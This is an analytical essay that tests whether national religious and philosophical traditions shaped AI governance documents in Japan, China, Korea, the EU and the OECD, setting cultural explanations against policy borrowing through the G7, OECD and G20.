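# Do National Religious and Philosophical Traditions Shape AI Governance Documents?

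## The documents, the traditions and the ways one could shape the other

An AI governance document is a published text that sets out how people should develop or use artificial intelligence. It can be a short list of non-binding principles or a statute with fines. Governments in Japan, China, South Korea, Europe and the United States have issued many such documents since the late 2010s, as have international bodies. Scholars disagree about why the documents differ. Some attribute the differences to national traditions, the religious or philosophical bodies of thought that a society hands down, such as Confucianism, Shinto, Buddhism, Christianity or Enlightenment liberalism. Others argue that the documents mostly repeat one another, or that political systems and economic interests explain the remaining differences.

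South Korea's national AI principles show how hard it can be to trace a document's wording to a tradition. In August 2026 the country's ministries jointly issued *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* ("AI Ethics Principles of the Republic of Korea"; 관계부처 합동, "relevant ministries, jointly", 2026). The ministries put human dignity first among their values and explain it as respect for every person as an end and not a means. This is very close to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's 1785 principle that one must treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Yet writers on AI ethics usually associate Korea with Confucianism. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, hold that Confucian philosophy shaped government in China and the rest of East Asia for centuries. The Korean ministries mention neither Confucius nor any Confucian virtue in their values and principles. Perhaps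 the drafters had read Kant, but they may equally have taken the phrase from international human rights language or meant something Confucian by it, and the wording alone is not enough to tell.

### The documents

A governance document can be soft law, which is official guidance without legal penalties, or hard law, which binds the people it addresses and which a regulator or a court can enforce.

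| Document | Issuer | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Social Principles | Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council (Cabinet Office) | March 2019 | Soft law |
| EU Ethics Guidelines | High-Level Expert Group of the European Commission | April 2019 | Soft law |
| OECD AI Principles | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | May 2019 | Soft law |
| China's Governance Principles | National expert committee on the governance of "new generation" AI | June 2019 | Soft law |
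| Korea's 2020 principles | Ministry of Science and ICT, with other ministries | December 2020 | Soft law |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | 2024 | Hard law |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | National Assembly | January 2025, in force January 2026 | Hard law |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | National Diet | 2025 | Statute without penalties |
| Korea's 2026 principles | Ministries jointly | August 2026 | Soft law, under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act |

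The last column leaves out some differences of degree. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a law, but parliament attached no penalties to it. Korea's AI Basic Act, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), requires foreign AI companies to name a representative in Korea and businesses to label what their AI systems produce. But according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, officials planned at least a year of guidance before any fines, and investigations only in exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations.

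Korea's two sets of principles carry no such threat. 과기정통부 (2020), Korea's science ministry, called the earlier set a moral and self-regulatory norm rather than binding law. The 2026 set has a basis in statute, but its issuers state that it has no legal force. Choi Kyoung-jin, an AI policy specialist at Gachon University, said in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* that "there are no sanctions for not following them."

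Non-binding texts can stay in use for years. The OECD's *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025), an entry in its database of national policies, lists Japan's 2019 principles as still active. Their three basic values now reach companies through a later document, the AI Guidelines for Business. *AIの進展に伴う課題と対応*, a white paper chapter from Japan's communications ministry (総務省), identifies ten principles in those guidelines: seven for each organisation to carry out itself and three to pursue with the rest of society.

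### The traditions

Confucianism goes back to the Chinese teacher Confucius (551–479 BCE) and his followers, who saw a person mainly in relation to others, as a child, parent, subject or ruler, with virtues to cultivate in each role. Fung and Etienne name four of these virtues, *ren* (humaneness), *yi* (appropriateness), *li* (rite) and *zhi* (wisdom), and connect them to an ideal of capable and virtuous leaders governing for the people, rather than government by the people. For AI, they take from Confucianism an emphasis on harmony, shared responsibility and the good of the community, and a preference for guiding developers over constraining them.

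Shinto is the indigenous religion of Japan. Its worshippers honour *kami*, spirits or deities that they associate with places, natural things and ancestors. Commentators on AI draw from Shinto the idea of techno-animism, an attitude that credits technology with human and spiritual characteristics. *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics* (Ziesche, 2023) repeats the common suggestion that this attitude gives Japanese people a greater affinity with robots, but Ziesche rightly calls the evidence anecdotal.

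Buddhism began in India around the fifth century BCE as a teaching about suffering and how to end it. Two of its ideas appear in writing on AI. The first is that people who build AI should work to reduce the pain of all sentient beings, and should train themselves morally to do so. The second is non-self, the doctrine that no permanent, unchanging self exists. Ziesche reports an argument that non-self makes worries about privacy misplaced, because there is no fixed person whose privacy could be invaded. Japan, China and Korea all list privacy as a principle, though one would expect countries with a Buddhist heritage to give it less weight on paper if this argument guided governments.

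In Christian thought, every person has worth because God made human beings in his own image, and that worth does not depend on achievement or failure. Catholic social teaching adds the common good, solidarity and a particular concern for the poor. Applied to AI, these ideas favour keeping moral responsibility with human beings and judging a system partly by its effects on the weakest people.

Enlightenment liberalism developed in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe. Its writers defended individual rights, the use of one's own reason and limits on the power of rulers. Kant gave it one of its strictest moral theories, a form of deontology, which holds that some duties apply whatever the consequences. Fung and Etienne trace the EU guidelines, which aim to protect individuals from harm by companies and the state, to this tradition and the memory of twentieth-century totalitarianism. The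 ideas that matter for AI are rights, autonomy, human oversight and transparency.

These descriptions are crude, and the traditions overlap a lot. Christians and Kantians both defend human dignity. "The common good of society", the second value in Korea's 2026 principles, would fit Confucian thought, but the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas also made the common good part of his definition of law. Countries also have more than one tradition. Japan has Buddhist and Confucian traditions as well as Shinto, and South Korea has more Christians than Buddhists. Assigning one tradition to each country therefore assumes part of what needs to be shown.

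### Four ways a tradition could shape a document

The most visible way a tradition could shape a document is by supplying its vocabulary. China's expert committee listed "harmony and friendship" first among its eight principles, and Fung and Etienne trace the phrase to a Confucian ideal of balance, in which people control extreme passions to avoid conflict. But a civil servant can copy "harmony" or "ends in themselves" from another text without adopting the philosophy behind it.

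A tradition might also affect which principles drafters choose and how they rank them. A drafter who puts the community before the individual might move privacy down the list or leave it off. Korea's documents offer limited evidence about ranking, because its ministries refused in both 2020 and 2026 to fix an order of priority and asked the people concerned to work out conflicts case by case. Readers can still examine which principles were selected, but unusual choices may have nothing to do with religion. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* has a separate principle of fair competition, which the EU group's seven requirements lack, but this seems to reflect industrial policy more than Shinto.

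Traditions could also shape what drafters mean by words that documents elsewhere use too. Fung and Etienne rest most of their case on such differences in meaning. They argue that the European guidelines protect privacy against both companies and the state, while the Chinese ones aim only at companies and malicious individuals. Japan and Korea have overlapping traditions, but their documents explain dignity differently. Japan's council linked it to the danger that people will depend too much on AI, or that someone will use AI to control their behaviour, while the Korean ministries wrote of ends and means. The Japanese text also allows for local meaning by asking readers to balance the use and protection of personal data in light of "the cultural background and common understanding of society". Such differences are easy to miss when counting principles, but they are also easy to invent, since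 a reader who expects a Confucian meaning can usually find one.

The remaining route is legal form, the choice between soft and hard law. A tradition might influence how far or how fast a government moves from one to the other, but something else has to explain when it moves. A Confucian heritage might lead a society to prefer moral guidance from above to enforceable rules, and a strong tradition of individual rights might lead it to prefer rules that citizens can enforce in court. But the dates in the table show that legal form can change while heritage stays the same. Korea went from non-binding standards in December 2020 to a binding statute in January 2025, and the EU went from guidelines to a regulation in about the same time.

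### Four tests of a causal claim

A resemblance between a tradition and a feature of a document is a reason to investigate whether the tradition caused the feature. It is weak evidence by itself, because these traditions are old and broad enough to resemble almost anything. Four tests set a stricter standard for such causal claims.

The feature must go beyond what every country's document contains. Human dignity alone fails this test. Japan's council listed it among its basic values, Korea's ministries did so in 2020 and 2026, and Korea's legislators put it in Article 1 of the AI Basic Act. Christianity or Kant may well be part of why officials all over the world now write about dignity, but that would not explain why one country's document differs from another's. The Korean wording about ends and means is a better candidate because it is more specific.

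Next, the drafting record must show a path from the tradition to the text. The record consists of minutes, drafts, membership lists, consultations and interviews with the people involved. Japan's council published a list of its 25 members, who were mostly professors, executives and research managers. None was listed with an affiliation to a shrine, a temple or a department of religion. The council's footnotes cite the EU expert group's draft guidelines of December 2018 and an American report on AI. This is some evidence that the council read foreign work, but no evidence that it drew on Shinto. A defender of the cultural view can reasonably reply that a tradition works through assumptions so familiar that nobody writes them down. But if influence leaves no trace in the record, the claim needs much stronger support from the other tests, because otherwise no finding could count against it.

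If a heritage explains a feature, other countries with the same heritage must also share that feature. Fung and Etienne describe a case that complicates their own argument. They attribute Chinese citizens' trust in the state partly to the Confucian habit of respecting the heads of state and family, but they also note that the Japanese, whose Buddhist and Confucian culture they call similar, trust their government less than many Europeans trust theirs. Either the heritage does not produce the trust or something in Japan overrides it (they mention the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident). This test can hardly be applied to Shinto, because it is the national religion of only one country, so claims about its influence must rely much more on the drafting record.

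Finally, rival explanations must fit the evidence less well. The main rivals are policy borrowing, in which a government takes its wording or rules from another government or an international body, and the influence of political systems and economic interests. For instance, a Confucian preference for moral example over compulsion would predict a text that urges rather than requires, and Korean ministries produced such a text in their 2020 standards. But in the preface they said they wanted self-regulation so as not to hold back research and industrial growth or unfairly burden companies seeking legitimate profit, and they gave no Confucian reason.

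## The view that traditions shape the documents

Writers who hold this view distrust the apparent agreement among AI guidelines. Fung and Etienne worry that readers mistake the close resemblance between the documents for a moral consensus. They point out that Kant's ethics, though meant to apply to every rational being, is not universal in practice. They think people with different moral doctrines often disagree about which questions to ask as well as about the answers. For instance, a liberal considering a plan for cameras in a public square may ask whose rights the cameras infringe, while a Confucian may ask whether the officials in charge are trustworthy. Two governments could therefore adopt the same principles and expect quite different things from them.

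There is also a political motive for the view. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, warns that non-Western countries may object to existing AI ethics and regulation as colonialism by other means, because it disregards their cultural values. This is a good reason to want more traditions in AI governance, but it is easily confused with evidence that traditions have already shaped the documents, which it is not. Checketts and Chan (2025), in *Social and Ethical Considerations of AI in East Asia and Beyond*, collect Confucian, Daoist and Christian reflections on AI. Such work can show what a tradition might contribute, but whether drafters drew on that tradition is a separate, historical question.

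### From ideas of government to principles for AI

Fung and Etienne answer the historical question by comparing China's Governance Principles with the EU Ethics Guidelines. Their argument about China goes roughly like this:

1. Confucian thinkers hoped to secure good government through the virtue of rulers more than through limits on their power.
2. People who grow up with this idea tend to see the state as a guardian and to trust it.
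3. Experts who write principles for such a public see little need to protect people from the state. They describe the good that AI should do for everyone and call on developers to help.

On this view, Enlightenment individualism and the memory of totalitarianism shaped the European principles. Drafters with this history in mind begin with the ways AI could hurt a person and write requirements to prevent them. As a result, the European principles mostly protect people from harm, while the Chinese ones mostly promote a common good.

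This argument is better than one that only attributes the word "harmony" to Confucius, because it explains several features of the documents with one idea. Fung and Etienne find that Chinese and European drafters differ on whom privacy rules are meant to restrain and on how much to leave to the conscience of developers. We should expect both differences if the drafters also differ in how far they trust the state.

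The low Japanese trust in government that Fung and Etienne mention counts against the second step, and so does survey research. Choi and Woo (2016) used the AsiaBarometer survey to test three explanations of political trust in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan: a social-psychological one, a cultural one, and one based on how well political institutions perform. Institutional performance explained trust best. People trusted their governments when they thought these managed the economy well and represented them politically. All three societies have a Confucian heritage, but it doesn't seem to be the main source of trust in any of them.

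Fung and Etienne could reply that all three are democracies, where people learn from elections to judge their rulers by results, and that deference may matter more in China. Some survey researchers find that deference to authority itself raises trust in East Asia. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the effect of Confucianism depend on the political system, so Fung and Etienne would be conceding a good deal to people who think the political system is the explanation.

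Japan is a problem for the third step too. In the principles that Japan's Cabinet Office published, the drafting council asked that AI services using personal data, "including use by the government", should not infringe anyone's freedom, dignity or equality. It also opened its first principle with the human rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards. These drafters, in a partly Confucian country, clearly thought about protecting people from the state. A defender of the theory can reply, probably correctly, that Japan took in liberal ideas with its postwar constitution, so its drafters also inherited Enlightenment ideas. But then the theory can't predict what a country with a Confucian heritage will write unless we also know which other ideas its institutions have absorbed.

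A more basic limit is that comparing only two documents cannot single out Confucianism as the cause of their differences. China and the EU also differ in political system, as Fung and Etienne acknowledge, and the documents differ in kind. China's committee issued eight short principles, while the EU's expert group wrote a guide of about forty pages with a checklist for developers. Some of what looks like Chinese indifference to a risk may just be brevity.

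Another complication is that official Chinese enthusiasm for technology may come from opponents of Confucianism. Fung and Etienne's title refers to "Mr. Science", a slogan of China's New Culture Movement, whose writers called around 1919 for "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy" to rescue the country. The slogan is a plausible source of today's enthusiasm, and many of these writers blamed Confucianism for China's weakness and wanted to get rid of it.

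Perhaps it is fairer to read the paper as an interpretation than as a causal test. It would then be a guide for Europeans who would otherwise misunderstand what a Chinese committee meant by "harmony". An interpretation can be correct with only two texts, but it still depends on what the people who used the words had in mind, and Chinese experts on AI ethics do not read only Chinese books. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a review of Chinese academic writing, identified 110 works that refer to ethical guidelines. Of these, 40 referred to the EU Ethics Guidelines, 21 to China's own Governance Principles, and 37 to the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from the fiction of the American novelist Isaac Asimov. These academics are not the drafting committee, but the range of their sources makes it hard to believe that the committee drew only on Confucian ideas.

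### Western caution and Japanese optimism

A second argument is based on far more documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 84 AI ethics guidelines and found eleven recurring values. Five appear in more than half of the guidelines: transparency, justice, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. The other six are beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity.

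Jecker and Nakazawa (2022), in *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics*, see a cultural divide in this list. They link the five common values, which they regard as precautionary, to the West, and the six less common ones, which they regard as optimistic, to Japan. If they are right, guidelines that people call international are mostly Western, and drafters should correct them by giving Japanese values more room.

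Jecker and Nakazawa draw much of their evidence from fiction. The word "robot" goes back to *R.U.R.*, a 1921 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, in which artificial workers rebel and exterminate humanity. They connect the play to the fears of factory workers who saw machines replacing them, and trace the killer robot through later Western films such as *The Terminator*. Their Japanese examples begin with Mighty Atom, known abroad as Astro Boy, whom the manga artist Osamu Tezuka introduced in 1951. Mighty Atom is a robot boy with an atomic heart who defends the country. Tezuka knew *R.U.R.* and deliberately replaced its evil machine with a friendly one.

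Jecker and Nakazawa offer religion as a deeper explanation of the same contrast. In their account, Jewish and Christian thinkers put human beings at the top of a hierarchy, so a robot that becomes too much like us threatens our rank, and anyone who befriends it is fooling themselves. Shinto does not emphasise hierarchy or separate spirit from matter, and people in Japan may honour gods even in sewing needles. They also quote the roboticist Masahiro Mori, who held that machines must share in the "buddha-nature" of dogs, insects and bacteria. When Sony stopped making parts for its robot dog AIBO, a repair company held funerals at a Buddhist temple for the dogs it had taken apart for spares.

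All this may be evidence of Japanese attitudes to robots, but it is much weaker evidence about guidelines, because Jecker and Nakazawa link those attitudes to the eleven values by judging which values fit which culture. They do not count how often Japanese and Western issuers name each value. Of the 84 documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, only four were Japanese and thirteen mention dignity. So even if all four Japanese documents mention it, at least nine of the thirteen came from elsewhere.

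Dignity and autonomy also have a place in Kantian and Christian thought, so they are odd choices for distinctively Japanese values. The guidelines do not present them as especially optimistic values, either. Jobin and colleagues found that drafters mostly wanted to preserve dignity, autonomy and freedom "in spite of" advances in AI, and rarely asked whether AI could promote them. The only specification of dignity they found was that humans have it and robots do not, which is the same hierarchy that Jecker and Nakazawa attribute to the West.

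Japan's own principles fit the sorting no better. The Cabinet Office text treats over-dependence on AI as a threat to dignity and calls for people to use AI "as a tool" for a richer life. It also has principles on privacy, on security, and on fairness, accountability and transparency, which cover most of the supposedly Western list.

The best reply is that Jecker and Nakazawa care less about where the six values come from than about how to interpret them. Jobin and colleagues criticise guideline writers for neglecting what AI could add to human freedom or dignity. A robot that lets a frail person go on living at home arguably increases that person's autonomy, and Japanese officials have thought about such uses more than most, as in the government's "Moonshot" research programme. Japan could therefore supply a hopeful interpretation of values that everyone already has. The proposal is sensible,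 and the Japanese council did write of AI helping people to show greater creativity. But it is much weaker than the claim about Western and Japanese values, and it implies nothing about which values a Japanese drafter will choose.

Even if Japanese documents were clearly more optimistic, religion would be only one of the possible causes on Jecker and Nakazawa's list. Tezuka said that Japan lost the war because of science and technology, and that this left the Japanese with an inferiority complex about science. A wish to catch up would explain a heroic robot without Shinto. Jecker and Nakazawa also mention the need for workers and carers in the world's oldest society, which would explain it too. They report that American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan held funerals for bomb-disposal robots, so people can mourn a machine without animism.

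Specialists on Japan also have doubts about the religious explanation. In *Robot Companions*, Gygi examines the ideology behind the claim that ancient animist beliefs make the Japanese accept robots. A more sympathetic research project, recorded in Japan's public grants database KAKENHI, found elements of techno-animism in some Japanese robotics research, but concluded that further study was needed to determine whether the attitude is unique to Japan.

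### Partners in society, tools in policy

If animist or Buddhist ideas affect how people regard machines, the effect might show in whether they treat AI as a tool or a partner. A tool has a function and a human master, while a partner is more like a companion, colleague or family member. In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, Gal (2019) uses this contrast to compare China, Japan and South Korea, looking separately at official policy, at academic thought and local practice, and at popular culture.

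South Korea views AI as a tool, according to the summary by Heath (2020) in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*. Its official guidelines place humans firmly above machines, though its television dramas portray robots as friends and lovers. Chinese officials and companies also lean towards viewing AI as a tool, but some Chinese researchers do not. The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, led by the scientist Yi Zeng, include the ideas that an AI should have privacy and that humans should not be biased against machines. A more radical proposal is to count AI as a new species within human society, which Gal links to the Chinese Buddhist belief that everything can be cultivated towards enlightenment.

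Of the three, Gal places only Japan on the partner side, because of its researchers, local customs and popular culture. She traces the religious rites for broken AIBO robot dogs to Shinto and Buddhist beliefs about objects. But Japanese policy has been moving towards the tool side, which Heath's summary attributes to a wish to stay in line with international discussion.

Gal finds a gap between officials and the rest of society in all three countries, even though officials share a heritage with their fellow citizens. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain governance documents by religion. Even if Buddhism and Shinto explain why people hold funerals for robot dogs, something else seems to shape the principles that committees write. In Japan, it was apparently the wish to stay in line with other governments.

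A defender can answer that the heritage survives in the larger vision, if not in the individual principles. Gal considers the extent of Japan's plans for living and evolving together with AI distinctive, and the Cabinet Office text calls for redesigning society "in every way" to prepare it for AI. But the council introduced that demand by listing Japan's problems, including an ageing population, labour shortages and emptying villages. A government with these problems and no animist tradition might well have made similar plans.

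Gal's best evidence that traditions shape these documents may be two texts from outside government regulation. In 2018 the Korean technology university KAIST adopted a code under which AI follows human intentions and, when several people are involved, follows the person with the highest priority or the closest relationship. Grading duties by rank and closeness is a very Confucian idea, and one would not expect to find it in a European code. China's national engineering ethics textbook also sets priorities that sound Confucian: responsibility before freedom, obligation before rights, the group before the individual and harmony before conflict. These phrases are much more specific than "dignity" or "fairness". But a socialist could also have written most of the Chinese list, and Heath reports it alongside efforts to bring the government's "core socialist values" into AI ethics. The Korean rule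 also has a possible practical explanation, since any machine that takes orders from several people needs some way to decide between them.

### Beneath the shared language

The broadest attempt to find such features is *Non-western AI ethics guidelines* (Hongladarom, 2023), a survey by two researchers in Thailand, Hongladarom and the research assistant Jerd Bandasak. They set out to cover every non-Western AI ethics guideline available in English or Thai. They found that the guidelines seem universal on the surface because they keep the language of Western ones, but also contain distinctive cultural elements. They attribute these elements to the broad traditions that inform the guidelines and to the people who drafted them.

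In *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, Hongladarom uses an example from the American philosopher Michael Walzer to explain how both can be true. Someone who sees foreign demonstrators on television with signs for "justice" may sympathise at once, but would probably disagree with them if both sides had to spell out what justice requires. In the same way, drafters in Bangkok and Brussels can both write "fairness" without agreeing on what it means. Hongladarom and Bandasak conclude from this that what people call universal in ethics rests on the wish of many cultures to live and work together, not on a moral standard above all cultures.

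Their main example of a distinctive element is that many non-Western guidelines tell readers to "be ethical" without specifying what that involves. On a cultural reading, "be ethical" may be a complete instruction in a tradition that teaches ethics by cultivating character, because a well-brought-up engineer would already know what it means. A Western drafter who cannot assume a shared upbringing would have to write the rules out.

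A bare two-word instruction could come from a tradition that teaches ethics as character, or from a drafter in a hurry. Western drafters are often vague too. Jobin and colleagues reviewed guidelines largely from the United States and Europe and found that they rarely defined responsibility or beneficence and often left privacy undefined. A defender of the first reading could reply that leaving "responsibility" undefined is different from giving no content at all. To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to ask the drafters or check whether the bare instruction is more common in countries where people learn ethics as character.

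Thailand offers a clearer test, because most Thais are Buddhists and the country's AI guideline has an unusual first principle, that AI should serve national competitiveness. In the version VietnamPlus reported, the principle also includes sustainable development. Hongladarom wonders how competitiveness could count as an ethical principle, and attributes its inclusion to the Thai bureaucracy, whose official language has been about economic development for decades. This explanation is local and convincing, but it doesn't involve Buddhism. The ministry also had outside help with the guideline from Mahidol University and Microsoft Thailand.

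*The Thailand national AI ethics guideline* (Hongladarom, 2021) describes a text caught between the desire to join the advanced economies and a strong desire to keep traditional values, and concludes that the drafters failed to resolve the tension. Tradition can therefore matter even if it does not prevail. But the most unusual thing about the guideline came from the desire to join the advanced economies.

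All these cases are hard to judge because drafters seldom give philosophical reasons. Hongladarom thinks that drafters must have some theory in mind and that it is a philosopher's job to spell it out, and goes on to recommend a Buddhist one. A philosopher can do this very well and still arrive at a theory that no drafter held. Readers have to guess unless a government names its source. According to *A Comparative Analysis of AI HRM Governance Approaches Across African Countries*, several African governments have done so, including South Africa, which names Ubuntu, the philosophy that people become persons through other people.

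## The view that governments draw on a shared stock of principles

When drafters name their sources, they often name foreign documents. For example, the footnotes to the 2019 principles from Japan's Cabinet Office include an EU draft. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) lists the sources of Japan's later AI Guidelines for Business, which include the EU AI Act, American and British guidance, and texts from the OECD, the G7 and the United Nations. Some scholars think this kind of borrowing explains why AI governance documents resemble each other. In their view, drafters meet at the same conferences, read each other's drafts and rely on the same few international texts. This view has a clear advantage over the cultural one because much of the borrowing left dated records.

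### From Takamatsu to Osaka

In April 2016 Japan hosted the technology ministers of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, in Takamatsu. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, proposed that they work towards international guidelines for AI research. Her ministry's handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, contains eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Under "ethics", the ministry asked developers to respect human dignity and individual autonomy.

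*Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), an official account from the same ministry, records that the other countries agreed to the proposal. But they agreed to discuss non-binding guidelines, not to the eight principles themselves. The Japan Times (2016) reported only that Takaichi found general support for further talks. The ministry's transcript of the closing press conference, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), suggests that AI mattered more to the hosts than to their guests. Takaichi called on the G7 to develop AI principles with the OECD and other bodies. The British, EU, Italian, American and German representatives then talked about internet access, data flows and industry, and none mentioned AI.

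Japan kept promoting its principles. The ministry set up an expert conference, which published draft guidelines in July 2017 with a ninth principle, "collaboration", about making AI systems work together. That September the G7 ministers, meeting in Turin, endorsed a "vision of human-centric A.I." and credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate. In October the ministry and the OECD held a conference on AI in Paris. Japanese officials have an interest in emphasizing Japan's role, but Sheehan of the OECD gave a similar account, telling Japan SPOTLIGHT that the OECD's work on AI began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan".

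According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD's digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to form an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. The OECD membership list shows that Wonki Min, a Korean vice-minister, chaired both the committee and the expert group. Two more Korean officials sat in the group, so Korea's government already knew the text well when it wrote its own standards in 2020. Japan sent two professors, Osamu Sudoh and Susumu Hirano. Other members came from the European Commission, the American government, Russia, Singapore, IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI, but none came from China.

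China did have a say a few weeks later, when Japan put AI principles before the G20, which includes the largest emerging economies. The Japan Times (2019) noted beforehand that China and Russia had not signed the OECD principles, and treated G20 adoption as uncertain. On 9 June 2019 the ministers agreed on an annex that draws on the OECD text, as they acknowledged in a footnote. They supported the five principles, including the commitment to "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", but only "took note" of the recommendations on national policy (G20, 2019). China's expert committee issued its own Governance Principles the same month.

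The table sets Takaichi's eight proposals beside the G20 text.

| Japan's proposal, April 2016 | Nearest passage in the G20 text, June 2019 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| User assistance, including opportunities for users to choose | No close match |
| Controllability by humans | "Capacity for human determination", as an example of a safeguard |
| Security; safety | Robustness, security and safety |
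| Privacy | Privacy and data protection, within human-centred values |
| Ethics: human dignity and individual autonomy | Dignity and autonomy, within human-centred values |
| Accountability of researchers and developers | Accountability of everyone who develops or operates AI |
| No match | Inclusive growth and sustainable development; the rule of law; democratic values; labour rights |

Yoshinaga concludes that the OECD principles reflect Japan's eight principles. The overlap is large, but it can't show how much Japan contributed, because most of these ideas were familiar to experts everywhere by 2019. The Japanese handout also started from older OECD guidelines on privacy and security, so some of the ideas Japan brought to the OECD had originally come from there.

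Even so, this history suggests that Asian governments helped write the principles rather than copying them from Western governments. A Japanese minister put dignity, autonomy and privacy on the G7's agenda three years before the OECD adopted them, and a Korean official chaired the group that drafted the OECD text. Their involvement doesn't show that the shared principles draw on Japanese or Korean traditions. Nothing in the eight proposals points to Shinto, Buddhism or Confucianism. The proposal with no close match, user assistance, is about consumers having options.

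### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan repeated the exercise when it next chaired the G7, in 2023. The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process that May, and by October they had agreed on eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. These cover matters such as testing for risks, reporting incidents and labelling AI-generated content. The G7 ministers stated that both texts build on the OECD AI Principles (G7, 2023).

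The same officials often served both the OECD and the G7. In *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*, Iida (2024) lists his titles as assistant vice-minister in Tokyo, chair of the OECD's digital policy committee and chair of the G7's Hiroshima working group. In *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, Teramura and Iida (2025) list him as chair of the OECD committee and of the Friends Group, which Japan set up for countries that support the process. The Friends Group had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. When one person chairs the meetings where two texts are developed, we can explain why the texts agree without a theory of culture.

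Yoshinaga nevertheless adds a cultural explanation, attributing the openness of the Hiroshima process to *wa*, a Japanese ideal of harmony and cooperation. This may describe how Japanese diplomats see their work, but a government that wants other countries to adopt its non-binding code has good reason to invite them to take part, whatever its traditions.

The G7 ministers also limited their agreement, since they expected "approaches and policy instruments" to vary among members. A shared stock of principles can therefore explain why documents list similar things, but not what legal form they take. The sharing also has political limits. The ministers presented the result as evidence that democracies can act quickly, and China belongs to the G20 but not to the G7.

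### Countries that were not at the table

Most governments had no part in drafting these texts, but many have adopted their principles. Smerchuar (2026), in *Emerging Ethical AI Governance in Southeast Asia through Global and Regional Frameworks*, attributes this to norm diffusion, the spread of international norms into regional and national policy. In 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued a voluntary guide to AI governance that draws on OECD and UNESCO principles. Smerchuar compared it with national documents from Singapore, Vietnam, Indonesia and Thailand. All four governments had adopted the core principles, most consistently transparency, privacy and fairness. They differed much more in whether they had agencies and procedures to apply the principles.

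These countries have very different religious histories. Most Indonesians are Muslims and most Thais are Buddhists, so a common heritage does not explain their shared principles well. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), which covers 74 national strategies, also reports growing agreement on principles.

Smerchuar's evidence has two problems. First, she took her list of principles from the OECD, UNESCO and ASEAN texts and then looked for them in the national documents. This method works well for finding borrowed principles but is likely to miss local ones, such as the national competitiveness that opens Thailand's guideline. Second, Hongladarom was already writing about the Thai guideline in 2021, so its drafters can't have borrowed from the 2024 ASEAN guide. They may well have borrowed from the OECD directly, but that would need separate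 evidence.

### Misunderstanding and disagreement

Governments may share many principles, but people in Europe, North America and East Asia still distrust each other's approach to AI. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) attribute much of this distrust to misunderstanding, which they argue matters more, relative to fundamental disagreement, than people usually suppose. They draw on a 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions, but don't measure how much distrust comes from each cause.

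Their main example is China's social credit system. Western commentators often describe it as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Scholars who have studied it describe a network of separate platforms, and many of its measures target fraud and corruption in local government. Chinese observers, in turn, often treat the United States as representative of the whole West, and so miss how much European and American privacy law differ. Language adds to English speakers' misunderstanding of China, because few of them can read Chinese, while Chinese researchers can usually read English.

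Privacy is a less convincing example. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues point out that China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to meet data privacy standards. The ban is good evidence that Chinese officials care about privacy. But it doesn't answer Fung and Etienne's point that the Chinese principles leave out protection against the state, since they would also expect a ministry to punish app makers.

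ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that some disagreements are real and deep, including those about the relationship between the individual, society and the state, but argue that people can cooperate in spite of them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called one form of this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a particular case without agreeing on the theory behind it. The philosopher John Rawls wrote of an "overlapping consensus", in which groups support the same norms for different reasons. For example, a Kantian and a Confucian could both support a rule that a human official must be able to overturn an AI system's decision, the Kantian because it protects the autonomy of the person affected, and the Confucian because a good official should answer for what is done in his name.

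The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objects that norms everyone can agree on may be too thin to have moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is sturdier if several traditions independently support it. For example, Buddhists and Western liberals can both support human rights. I think which view is right depends on the norm.

The statement "AI should be fair" is easy to agree with because it rules out almost nothing. The G20 principle that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system is much more specific, and people with quite different philosophies can still accept it.

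ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as a practical agreement between countries that disagree about ethics. This example counts against their argument, because no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. Countries agree most easily when they have little to give up, and this may also be true of AI principles.

### Joint authorship

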